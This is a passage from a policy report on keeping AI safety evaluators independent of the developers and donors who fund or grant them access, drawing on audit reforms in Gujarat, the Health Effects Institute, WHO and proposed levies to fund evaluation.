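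**Relatives and friends.** The AEF-1 standard covers shares held by a spouse, a spousal equivalent or a dependant. Bak-Coleman imagines a founder who gives all his shares to his sister and then evaluates the company. AEF-1's list doesn't include siblings, and neither does Transluce's recusal rule, which names the same three relationships. AEF-1 also has a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which an honest evaluator would surely apply to the sister, but a checklist is most useful for evaluators who would rather overlook such a conflict. METR has gone beyond the list by disclosing its staff's social ties to employees of AI companies.

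Bak-Coleman's imaginary founder also worries that a critical report would mean no more invitations. AEF-1's rules on ownership, control and staff conflicts do not remove that worry, and a standard adopted by evaluators cannot make a developer invite them back. The Forum's letter calls for protection from retaliation, but its examples are lawsuits and lost funding, and a company can decline to renew an agreement without giving a reason.

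The clauses on control and employment do not apply to a philanthropist with shares in Anthropic, who is neither the company under test nor a member of the evaluation staff. The general duty to disclose might apply, but only if the evaluator knows what its donors own. To find out, a board could ask anyone who gives more than a set amount to declare their holdings in AI developers.

The first three objections are mostly about findings bias. Even a perfect rule on relatives would not change what an evaluator studies, but the hope of another invitation or grant could. Money from people with stakes in developers does not always have that effect. Transluce, which got more than a third of its 2025 revenue from developers' staff, has published a report on how chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, behave in conversations about mental health. The subject is unflattering to the industry. Luke Hewitt,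 a co-author of the report, had earlier consulted for OpenAI, which Bak-Coleman cites as another example of the gap on past work.

### Access without money

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how a developer can restrict what an evaluator publishes even if the evaluator takes none of its money. METR (2026) worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its account before publication. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions after the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight.

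Pressure on the choice of topics starts earlier, and the developer need not threaten anyone. New models appear every few months, and few people are interested in a report on last year's model. An evaluator's staff know which developer gave them access, which subjects it was happy to discuss and when the agreement ends. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance allows developers to choose when and how deeply to engage assessors, based on what they expect will produce useful results. Proposing to study something the company would rather keep private is therefore riskier for the evaluator's future access than proposing a subject the company welcomes.

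Access can also be more concentrated than money. METR produced 12 of its 15 reports on particular models in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. If both companies had refused access, those 12 reports (80%) could not have appeared in the same form. A donor that supplied 80% of METR's budget would cause widespread concern.

An evaluator can reduce this dependence on its own. It can budget for model use at full price, so it could keep working if the free tokens stopped. It can reserve part of its time for models that are already public, as METR did with its reports on DeepSeek and Qwen. It can also cap access as well as income, for example by letting no developer supply the material for more than a third of its projects in any three-year period. An evaluator that specialises in unreleased models would find such a cap hard to meet, because only a few companies have any worth studying.

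Other protections require a signed agreement with the developer. It could last for several model releases, let the evaluator choose its questions within a broad field, and require the developer to explain each refusal in writing. It should also allow redactions only for listed reasons and forbid ending the agreement because of unwelcome findings. GovAI's proposal of continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter, would stop the developer from choosing when it is scrutinized. None of this helps if the developer refuses to sign, so the strongest rule would take away its choice of evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators for roughly this reason.

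### Clauses for the choice of topics

A board that wants to protect its agenda has to write most of the clauses itself, because the existing policies have so few to copy. Five would cover much of the ground:

- The board publishes its priorities before each round of fundraising, and no funder takes part in setting them.
- An earmark that exceeds planned spending on its topic needs the board's approval and a written reason.
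- A fixed share of core money goes to subjects that no funder or developer has offered to support.
- The annual report lists the grants the body declined and the access that developers refused.
- No contract may hide a funder's name or prevent the body from doing other work.

The second clause turns the binding test into a rule. The board could still say yes, but it would have to explain why the plan should change.

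The third clause is the most expensive. For an evaluator with $10 million a year in core money, a tenth would be $1 million, enough for two studies the size of the $500,000 project on emotional dependence. Staff might still pick subjects they expect a donor to like next year, so someone with no fundraising duties should make the choice. Some donors will dislike appearing on a list of declined grants, so the body could publish the topic and amount without the donor's name.

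A state institute can use fewer of these clauses, since the minister who funds it may also set its topics. It could still ask the minister for written instructions and publish them. Readers could then tell whether the institute had studied a subject and found nothing or was told not to study it.

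## Checking that the rules hold: results from other fields

Rules that keep funders out of AI evaluation are too new for anyone to know how well they work. Other fields have used similar rules long enough to have results, and one group of researchers tested a set of them in a randomised experiment.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1995, farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat sued the state government because factories were dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to have a yearly audit by an outside firm, which each plant chose and paid. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the state's pollution board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. On paper, these safeguards are stricter than most of what AI evaluators have adopted.

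Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board on a two-year experiment. It covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have this kind of audit. At a random half of them, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- They paid auditors from a central pool at a flat rate of about $900. Other plants paid about $480, which was less than a proper audit cost.
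- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the readings again.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the colleges' readings earned more.

The old system was corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for boiler dust, but the colleges' measurements showed that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

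Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The changes reduced these false reports by 80%, or 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. An overseer may likewise learn less from an evaluator's good reputation than from how the evaluator gets its work and its money.

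Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and colleagues belong, reports a 28% fall in both air and water pollution. The original figures support this only for water, since the change in air pollution could have been due to chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also made the average fall larger. When the researchers capped extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

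Nearly all the reduction in pollution came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The board usually reserved closure notices and power cuts for extreme violations, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. This supports the campaigners who say that an AI evaluation matters only if failing it has consequences.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If nobody checked their readings, auditors could keep a higher fee or return some of it to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Among the individual parts, the evidence is best for the bonus, because reported pollution jumped when it began.

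Gujarat adopted only part of the reforms. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the board's leaders approved them in 2012 but had to wait until 2015 for the court's permission. They then introduced fixed fees and random assignment, which software can apply, across the state. Four years later, the unannounced rechecks, which would reveal whether auditors were still telling the truth, had not started, and officials were reading the audit reports themselves instead. No official gave a reason, though 3ie, which helped pay for the experiment, suggests a shortage of staff or money, or resistance from auditors. J-PAL's account, last updated in 2022, does not mention the missing rechecks.

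India's national rules of August 2025 also assign auditors at random. But two law students point out in *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (Law and Other Things) that an official's findings override an auditor's if the two conflict, and that nobody has to publish the audit. An official who overrules an auditor must give written reasons and get senior approval, which is some protection.

An AI developer that pays its evaluator, or decides which evaluators to admit, has much the same power over them as a Gujarati plant had over its auditor. Rechecking should work well for AI evaluations too. If an evaluator produces five reports a year and another body repeats the tests behind a random 20% of all such reports, the chance that it rechecks at least one of the five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Random assignment is harder because there are only a few developers and a few qualified evaluators. AI tests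 also rarely have a legal limit or an agreed method of measurement.

The experiment also provides no evidence about agenda bias, because the regulator had fixed the list of pollutants and every auditor measured the same ones. Rechecking those measurements can expose false readings, but it won't detect a harmful pollutant that is missing from the list.

### Why honest methods are not enough

The Gujarati auditors made numbers up, but medical researchers have found a subtler pattern in studies that are mostly competent. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by funder. It was a review for Cochrane, a network that pools the results of medical research. Manufacturer-funded studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies and drew favourable conclusions 1.34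 times as often. If 60% of the other studies reported favourable results, about 76% of the manufacturer-funded ones would.

The usual measures of quality did not explain the gap. Company-funded trials were more likely to properly conceal which patients were receiving the drug. Companies may pay for trials of products that already look promising, which would account for some of the difference. But a sponsor can also skew the published results without misreporting any data, by comparing its drug with a weak dose of a rival, choosing an outcome on which its drug does well, or leaving a trial with poor results unpublished.

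This is the main reason to separate payment from reporting, and to do so before the study starts. An AI developer could similarly offer an older version of its model for testing, or steer an evaluator towards a task on which its safeguards work well.

### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), an American non-profit, has kept its funding separate from its research agenda for more than forty years. In 1977 the US Congress made vehicle companies test how their vehicles' exhaust affected health. The companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distrusted each other, and each produced science to defend its own position. In 1980 they set up HEI to do research that both could believe, according to *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022), written while Greenbaum was HEI's president.

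The EPA and the vehicle industry jointly fund HEI's main programme. The EPA gave $25 million for the five years to March 2025. The sponsors approve the members of the board, who cannot be affiliated with them. The board appoints a research committee, which chooses studies by open competition, and a separate review committee, which critiques the results. The sponsors have no say in either appointment. HEI publishes all results with the review committee's commentary and takes no position on policy. For studies that involve human subjects or are likely to influence regulation, outside auditors check the work halfway through.

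The agenda is less well protected. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) writes a research plan every five years after consulting its sponsors, other officials, campaigners and scientists, and its committees make the final choice of priorities. But HEI's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025) also describes the plan as the basis on which sponsors renew their funding, so a car maker that cannot pick a study can still decline to pay for a plan it dislikes. Different sponsors also fund different subjects. Vehicle makers support the work on traffic, oil and gas companies help pay for the work on energy, and charities and development agencies pay for research in poorer countries. A subject that interested none of them would be hard to fund.

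The best outside evidence that both sides accept HEI's findings dates back to 1986, when HEI had finished only four of its 49 projects. In *Air Quality Standards*, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that EPA and industry officials considered HEI's work credible and objective. Their reservations were about its agenda. The EPA rated at least 44% of the research as highly relevant to current policy, and GAO thought more open dialogue could raise the number of projects both sides found relevant. Keeping sponsors out of the choice of studies may have made the research less relevant to them.

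HEI faced a harder test after 1997, when the EPA based new limits on fine particles partly on two studies that linked the particles to early death. Industry groups and lawmakers questioned the studies. The EPA, industry and Congress all asked HEI to reanalyse the data, and in 2000 it confirmed the original findings. The critics' choice of HEI is good evidence that they trusted it, although vehicle makers were only one of the industries affected.

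The 2010 review of traffic pollution by the Health Effects Institute (HEI) concerned its sponsors' products more directly, because it found strong evidence that such pollution makes children's asthma worse. HEI still listed 19 vehicle and engine makers among its sponsors in its annual report for 2025. Few bodies can point to sponsors who stayed for fifteen years after a report like that, although the list is HEI's own account and does not show how much each company gave.

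HEI's structure probably holds because its two main funders want different things. A study that favoured one would alarm the other, and car makers, who face regulation anyway, have reason to want evidence that the regulator will accept. An AI evaluator funded by developers and a government could copy HEI's committees fairly easily, but its funders might be less suspicious of each other if the government, like Britain's, also looks to AI companies for growth.

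### The alcohol trial at the National Institutes of Health

When the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) planned a large trial of moderate drinking, it had a firewall between the funders and the research, but its own staff bypassed it. The trial was to randomly assign about 7,800 people to have one drink a day or none, then follow them for around six years to see who developed heart disease. Alcohol companies were to provide about two-thirds of the planned $100 million. They would pay a charity that Congress had created to raise private money for NIH, and would have no part in the research.

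The New York Times reported in March 2018 that officials and scientists had courted the companies years earlier. An NIH working group investigated and confirmed the main points that June. Staff at the NIH institute for alcohol research had sought the industry's money in 2013 and 2014, although NIH policy forbade it, and had hidden important facts from colleagues. They had also favoured one team of researchers before the supposedly open competition. NIH ended the trial the same month the working group reported, after 105 people had enrolled.

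The charity kept the companies away from the trial once it was under way, but the important decisions had already been made. The trial's question suited the companies, so they didn't need to touch the data. The working group also doubted the design, because the trial was suited to finding a benefit for the heart but was too small and short to measure harms such as cancer. Even an accurate result could therefore have misled people about whether to drink.

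A state institute that runs a research fund with company money is in a similar position. Nothing public suggests that the staff of Britain's Alignment Project behaved like those at NIH, but its overseers would still need to know who approached OpenAI for its £5.6 million and what research they told the company the money would fund.

The NIH case gives limited reassurance about detection, because reporters, rather than the firewall, caught the problem. NIH then acted within a few months, which was much better than letting the trial run for a decade.

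### The WHO Foundation

An intermediary charity can also hide who the donors are. WHO publishes every contribution it receives, with the donor's name and the purpose. In 2020 a separate charity, the WHO Foundation, began raising money for it from companies and rich individuals, including sources that WHO may not approach directly. *Who funds the WHO Foundation?* (Maani, Adrion and Collin, 2025) added up what the foundation disclosed about its donations.

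| Period | Donations disclosed | From unnamed donors | From unnamed donors giving over $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 to December 2021 | $28.2 million | 34% | 10% |
| 2022 | $38.4 million | 73% | 63% |
| 2023 | $16.1 million | 87% | 80% |
| Whole period | $82.8 million | 62% | 48% |

The foundation's chief executive defended anonymity by saying that named donors get pestered for money. That may be a fair reason to withhold the name of someone who gave $500, but it is a much weaker reason in the case of the single anonymous gift of more than $11 million in 2023, which made up over two-thirds of that year's donations.

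The founders had also promised flexible money for WHO, but donors tied most gifts to an appeal, a fund or an issue, such as Covid-19 or the war in Ukraine. The largest purpose was the foundation's own running costs, at just under $40 million. Maani and colleagues put this at about 56% of the total, but by their own figures it is 48%. The anonymous $11 million also went to running costs, so an unknown donor paid for much of the staff who decide which other donors to approach.

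None of this shows that a donor changed WHO's agenda, and the sums are too small to have moved it far. WHO received $8.0 billion for 2020–21, compared with $28 million from the foundation's first period. Some matches between donor and subject are suggestive. Meta, for example, paid for work in WHO's communications and digital health department while facing criticism over health misinformation on its platforms. The foundation's gift policy excludes only makers of tobacco and firearms, and it has advertised "unparalleled access to WHO" to corporate partners.

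This was a failure of disclosure. WHO's own rules stayed in place, but they did not apply to the separate charity linked to it. The same could happen to the American government's AI centre if Congress adopted the proposal to attach a fundraising foundation to its parent institute. The law could prevent this by requiring the foundation to follow the strictest disclosure rule of the body it supports.

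### A foundation with one funder

In 2017 the tobacco company Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year for 12 years to a new grant-maker, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Its founder, Derek Yach, had helped create WHO's tobacco treaty. Under its rules, the company was to have no influence over the foundation's research. WHO refused to work with the foundation and urged governments to do the same. The deans of 17 North American schools of public health said they would not take its money.

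The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, funded by Philip Morris, worked mainly on getting smokers to switch to less harmful products, which Philip Morris sells, and on finding other crops for tobacco farmers. It gave much less attention to taxes and advertising bans, on which WHO's treaty relies. *The Philip Morris-funded Foundation for a Smoke-Free World* (Legg, Peeters and colleagues, 2019) reports that the foundation spent about $7.6 million on public relations and $6.5 million on research grants in 2018, according to its tax return.

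The company had settled on product switching as the theme before the foundation hired anyone, so it gave up little influence by promising not to interfere afterwards. Switching may well save lives, and a grant to study it need not produce a false result. The company also kept control of the total funding. It cut its future payments by about half in 2020, then made a last grant and ended the arrangement in 2023. The foundation has since changed its name to Global Action to End Smoking.

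The comparison applies only partly to the evaluators that developers now give access to, because they do not depend on one company for all their money. It would apply much better to a new institute that a single AI developer endowed to study, say, the benefits of AI companions. Good scientists might also refuse to work there, as the deans did, which would leave the research to people less concerned about its funding.

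### Signs to check

An overseer, such as a board member or ministry official, can look for the same problems at an AI safety body without guessing at anyone's motives. Each sign in the table has innocent explanations, so finding one is a reason to ask more questions, not proof of a problem.

| Check | Evidence to request | Worrying answer | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who first proposed the topic? | Earliest messages with the funder; priorities from before the grant | The funder, or staff who pitched it to suit the funder | The funder knew of a real problem first |
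| Who saw the protocol? | Dated drafts and comments | The funder saw it early and the design became easier to pass | The developer had to arrange access or fix a technical error |
| Which results went unpublished? | A list of every study begun, with its outcome | Missing studies mostly concern funders | Security, or a test that did not work |
| Did funding survive an unwelcome report? | Renewals and access before and after | Support ended soon afterwards | The grant was due to end anyway |

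Finding out where a topic came from is the most useful check for agenda bias, but it is usually the hardest for an outsider because published grant agreements start too late to show it. At NIH, the evidence was in emails and meetings from years before the trial. A board should therefore have staff record the first contact with any large funder and with any developer that supplies access.

An AI developer that sees a test protocol in advance can prepare for the test. In Gujarat, plants knew when their auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day, so the colleges visited unannounced. An evaluator often has to tell a developer something about the test to get access, but it can withhold the exact tasks. It can also keep dated drafts so that a reviewer can see what changed after the developer commented.

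Counting unpublished results requires a complete list of studies, which an evaluator should start before it knows the results. The numbers will be small. Suppose the evaluator publishes nine of ten studies that involved no developer but only six of ten that involved one. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 30% of the time, so an overseer would have to read the reasons for the five missing studies. The overseer should treat a company's request not to publish differently from a broken test.

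Whether funding survives a critical report takes longest to judge. Anthropic let METR publish a second critical assessment two weeks after the first, but work on the second had probably begun before the first appeared. Renewals over several years would be better evidence, but only if some of the reports were unwelcome, because a funder has no reason to drop an evaluator that never causes it trouble.

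Judging a body by its policies can also miss interests that the policies leave out. *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships* examined five large American health foundations and found that their disclosure rules covered employees but did not always extend to board appointments or to the foundations' investments. The W. K. Kellogg Foundation, for instance, had $4.1 billion in shares of the cereal company Kellogg, while an employee might have had to declare owning just a few. An AI safety body that asks large donors to declare their holdings should therefore include foundations' endowments.

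## Widening the funding base with dues, pools and levies

An AI safety body can follow every rule on funders' influence and still have to close if its main funder stops paying. It would be safer with more funders, or with funders who could not easily leave. WHO has tried to do this with higher membership fees, and the UN and the World Bank with pooled funds. In AI, most proposals would make developers pay without letting them choose who tests their models.

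### WHO's higher fees

In 2022 the World Health Assembly set out to raise members' fees to half of WHO's base budget by about 2030. It then approved a 20% increase for 2024–25 and another for 2026–27. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Budget Replenishment Text Keeps Door Open to ‘Earmarked’ Donations* gives a total budget of $6,834 million for 2024–25, with $5,686 million to come from voluntary contributions. That leaves about $1,150 million, or 17%, from fees. The article puts the share at 20%, which may be a mix-up with the size of the increase.

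A second increase of 20% brings the fees to about $1,380 million. That is 33% of WHO's reduced budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27, but would have been 26% of the $5.3 billion it first planned. Seven percentage points of the apparent progress towards the target therefore came from the budget cut.

The United States was due to pay 22% of the fees, or about $300 million of the new total. If nobody replaces that money, WHO will collect about $1,075 million, less than it was due after the first increase alone. The loss would cancel roughly 70% of what both increases added. The United States also left without paying its fees for 2024 and 2025. Fees are compulsory only for states that want to remain members, so an organisation that relies on one state for more than a fifth of its fees still depends on that state's goodwill.

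A 10% ceiling on any one member's share would have limited the loss from the American exit to about $140 million, but the other members would have had to pay more from the start, which many had resisted for decades. An AI safety body financed by several governments would face the same choice, and it would be easier to settle before the largest government got used to paying most of the bill.

Besides the fees, the reform included an investment round, planned for late 2024, in which WHO would ask donors for several years' money at once. A working group of member states had advised WHO to move away from earmarked gifts because they skew its work. But the draft decision that Health Policy Watch obtained let donors keep earmarking, and called only for more transparent reporting of where the money went and what it achieved. The United States was widely believed to have made this a condition of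 its support. Four campaign groups called the text the "institutionalisation" of earmarking.

That criticism is harsh but largely fair, since an investment round makes donations more predictable without giving WHO more say over their use. But WHO may have had little choice, because 83% of its budget came from donations and it could hardly turn away the donors who insisted on earmarks.

### Pools at the UN and the World Bank

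Donors who won't give core money may still agree to pool their contributions. Under the UN Funding Compact of 2019, member states promised to raise the core share of funding for the UN's development work to 30% by 2023. They also promised to raise the share of earmarked money that goes through agencies' thematic funds from 3% to 6%. In return, the agencies promised clearer reporting and closer cooperation.

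The core share was 18.8% in 2023. Donors could have raised it to the 30% target without giving more in total by converting about one earmarked dollar in seven to core funding. They could also have reached the target by cutting earmarked money almost in half and holding core funding steady, which would have left the agencies much poorer. A target set in dollars is harder to meet by accident. The target for thematic funds looks just as distant at UNDP, where such funds supplied about 2.5% of earmarked money in 2025.

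The compact's weakness is that no donor loses anything by missing a collective target. A finance ministry that converts its own earmarks gives up control straight away, while the benefit goes to the whole system.

The World Bank, by contrast, had too many small trust funds. In 2019 it ran 529 trust funds, each with its own agreement and reports, and 70% of them together held only 7% of the money. The Bank has since been merging trust funds into umbrella programmes. Each covers one theme and has common reporting and a council where donors meet the Bank's staff.

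This should save a good deal of paperwork, and staff may get more freedom to move money within a theme. It does less to reduce donors' influence on the agenda. Even if the Bank had merged all the small funds and removed every restriction on them, 93% of the trust fund money would have been as restricted as before. Donors still choose which umbrella fund to pay into, so a subject without one can go unfunded, much as the theme of Britain's Alignment Project excludes research on emotional dependence.

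### What the law requires of AI developers

Dues and pools depend on governments and donors agreeing to give up some control. A legislature can also order AI developers to pay for outside evaluation, though most have not yet done so.

The EU's AI Act does not explicitly require audits of developers' own evaluation procedures (Fortune, 2026). Under the code of practice that accompanies the Act, however, developers whose models could pose systemic risks must give outside evaluators free access and, in some situations, have an independent assessment done, as Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Companies do not have to follow the code if they show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Free access does not cover evaluators' staff costs, which fall to whoever commissions the work, usually the developer.

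California's new law on evaluators, SB 813, requires a state agency to write criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", but it does not require anyone to undergo an audit (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A designated organisation may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. It must report every year on any change in its funding that affects its independence. The company still chooses its evaluator, as in Gujarat before the experiment.

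An earlier version of the law would have created a state commission to set safety standards. Late amendments removed the commission and made clear that audits are voluntary. BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed the changes but still called the law premature. A companion law sets up a public registry of AI auditors.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who backed both laws, worries about the arrangement they leave in place. In Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), a CalMatters story, she describes evaluators who say they have to be careful because they want companies to "let us back in". Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend in November whether the state should require embedded evaluators.

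Illinois has gone further than California. According to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, large developers there must have an independent audit every year from 2028, by auditors who are "financially independent" of them. If the state decides that an ordinary audit fee breaks this rule, someone other than the developer will have to pay the auditor, and Illinois would need something like a common fund. If the state allows such fees, evaluators will gain customers but remain financially dependent on them.

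### Who would collect, allocate and choose

The proposals for AI differ most in who would choose the topics. Some of the costs below are illustrations, and the rest are estimates.

| Proposal | Who collects | Who allocates | Who chooses the topics | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fund | An independent non-profit, mainly from AI developers | The non-profit | The non-profit, within approved methods | $10–50 million a year from each leading developer |
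| Clearinghouse | A federal body, from companies that opt in | The same body, which assigns auditors | Mostly whoever writes the audit standards | Depends on how many opt in |
| Compulsory levy | A regulator or fund administrator | The administrator | Lawmakers, unless they reserve a share for others | $150 million a year in the example below |
| Public tests | The tax authorities | A government agency | The agency and its ministers | $84 million a year for the American AI centre's full workload, by IFP's estimate |
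| Long institutional grant | Nobody: the donor pays directly | The recipient's board | The board | $50 million for five years at $10 million a year |

Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. For companies with capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, they note, the payments would be in the range of what large American companies pay their financial auditors. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, move them between companies after a set period and protect those who report interference. Philanthropies could also contribute.

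The weakest part of the plan is that the first money would come through the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body. Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent non-profit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, but the founding companies might decide the fund's scope before the non-profit had any staff. The tobacco-funded foundation shows how much a company can decide at that stage. Tlaie held a fellowship at SaferAI, which rates AI companies and might apply for money from the fund.

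The Federation of American Scientists proposes funding its clearinghouse with an opt-in fee and having it assign auditors to audits. Assigning auditors directly addresses the problem Bauer-Kahan describes, because an auditor would no longer need the company to invite it back. But a developer that expects a bad report can decline to opt in, unless customers or insurers insist on the audit.

The industry may set up its own testing body first. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body to test models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a regulator funded by the American brokers it oversees. Such a body could start quickly and would know the technology well. But it would also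 let the companies under test help choose the tests, so most of its board would need to come from outside the industry.

Kalkar and colleagues favour charging companies fees like those that American drug makers pay their regulator and listed companies pay the board that oversees their auditors. Companies would not choose their evaluators, and a protected reserve would pay for a second opinion when a company disputed a finding. Several of these authors work for evaluation organisations, so they too might gain from the scheme.

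Their main complaint, however, is that the American laws and bills they list mostly focus on catastrophes when they specify a type of risk. A draft bill from Anthropic would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A levy tied to that definition could be independent of the companies and still fund no work on emotional dependence, discrimination or unreliable medical advice. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to decide which systems need independent checks, partly to keep evaluators' own beliefs from setting the agenda. But lawmakers can overlook risks too, so it seems wise to reserve part of any levy for subjects the law leaves out.

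Brundage and colleagues add insurers and business customers as possible payers. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, because both have more interest than the developer in an accurate assessment. An insurer, though, would mostly care about harms its clients might have to pay for, and would have very little interest in a slow social harm that nobody can sue over. They recommend no payment model, because there is hardly any evidence on how the alternatives perform. Gujarat's central pool is one of the few that researchers have tested, and it was only one part of a package of changes.

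### A worked levy

Suppose five developers together spend $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, and a law requires each to pay 0.05% of its spending into an independent fund.

| Developer | Capital spending | Levy | Share of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 billion | $50 million | 33% |
| B | $80 billion | $40 million | 27% |
| C | $60 billion | $30 million | 20% |
| D | $40 billion | $20 million | 13% |
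| E | $20 billion | $10 million | 7% |
| Total | $300 billion | $150 million | 100% |

The fund could spend $15 million on administration, $15 million on repeating a sample of tests, $90 million on assessments required by law and $30 million on subjects nobody else will support. That $30 million would pay for sixty studies the size of the $500,000 project on emotional dependence. Developer A would lose only 50 cents for every $1,000 it invests.

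Developer A also supplies a third of the money, a larger share than the United States paid at WHO. If the scheme were voluntary and A left, a reserve of half a year's spending would cover the gap for 18 months while the fund looked for a replacement. A legal duty to pay would prevent A from withdrawing, but income would still rise and fall with the industry. If AI investment fell by 40%, the levy would bring in $90 million, perhaps just when struggling developers were tempted to cut corners on safety. Charging each company on its average spending over three years would keep income at $130 million in the first year of the fall.

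Capital spending is also an awkward basis for a levy. A developer that rents its computing power may own very little equipment, so the levy would fall on the company it rents from. A company with a large cloud business could argue for years over which of its buildings count as AI. A levy on the computing power each developer uses, rented or owned, would be fairer, but developers would have to report their use.

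The harder problem is finding people to do the work. If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year including overheads (another assumption), the $135 million left after administration would pay for 270 of them, or nearly eight organisations the size of METR. The field doesn't have nearly that many to spare. GovAI warns that embedded assessments alone may force evaluators to move staff away from pre-release testing and research. A sudden levy could do the same on a larger scale by drawing people into well-paid compulsory audits and away from the neglected subjects it was meant to help. I would phase the levy in over several years and spend much of the early money on training.

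### Tests as public infrastructure

Regulators, customers and rival developers can all learn from a good test's scores without paying for the test, while the organisation that wrote it gets only part of the benefit. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models this problem. In simplified form, society should spend more on a test as long as the next dollar adds at least a dollar of value, but a private producer who captures only a fraction α of that value stops sooner.

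Suppose spending I million dollars on tests creates 20√I million dollars of value. The best level of spending is then $100 million, but a producer who captures 30% of the value would stop at $9 million. The square root is chosen for convenience, so the size of the gap means little, but there is a gap whenever the producer captures less than all of the value.

In the same model, a single grant is not enough because tests become less informative as AI systems improve. A question that every system answers correctly no longer distinguishes between them. The most informative questions are near the limit of what the systems can do, and each new round of them requires scarcer and more expensive experts. Esposito and Zhang conclude that testing needs sustained public or quasi-public money, along with hidden questions and independent governance.

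Public testing already exists on a small scale. In July 2026 NIST, the American standards agency, announced a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. NIST supplies the data, measures and scoring, and developers volunteer their models. The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. These may be sensible places to start, but none of them concerns the risks that most worry AI safety bodies, and the government can change the agency's priorities, as it did at NIST's AI centre in 2025. A board with fixed terms and members from outside government would protect public tests better than an annual budget line does.

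### Longer grants to whole organisations

Philanthropies could replace project grants with multi-year grants to whole institutions without waiting for any law. Adan and colleagues treat continuity as a separate condition of independence, alongside freedom of judgement and the practical ability to run and repeat tests. An evaluator that can publish freely may still be unable to check the next model if its grant runs out first.

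A long grant without earmarks lets the recipient's board choose the topics, but the donor still chooses the recipient, and a subject that no recipient studies would have to wait years for another chance. Long grants also favour established bodies and make it harder to withdraw from one that does poor work. A review halfway through could make withdrawal easier, if the grant agreement limited the review to competence and good management so that the donor could not use it to reopen the choice of topics.

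The timing of grant renewals matters nearly as much as the length of the grants. Suppose four donors each give an evaluator a quarter of its budget for four years. If all the grants end together, the whole budget is up for renewal in the fourth year, and staff may spend the third year trying to please all four donors. If one grant ends each year, no more than a quarter of the budget is up for renewal at a time. Donors could easily agree to stagger the grants this way by making some of the first ones shorter.
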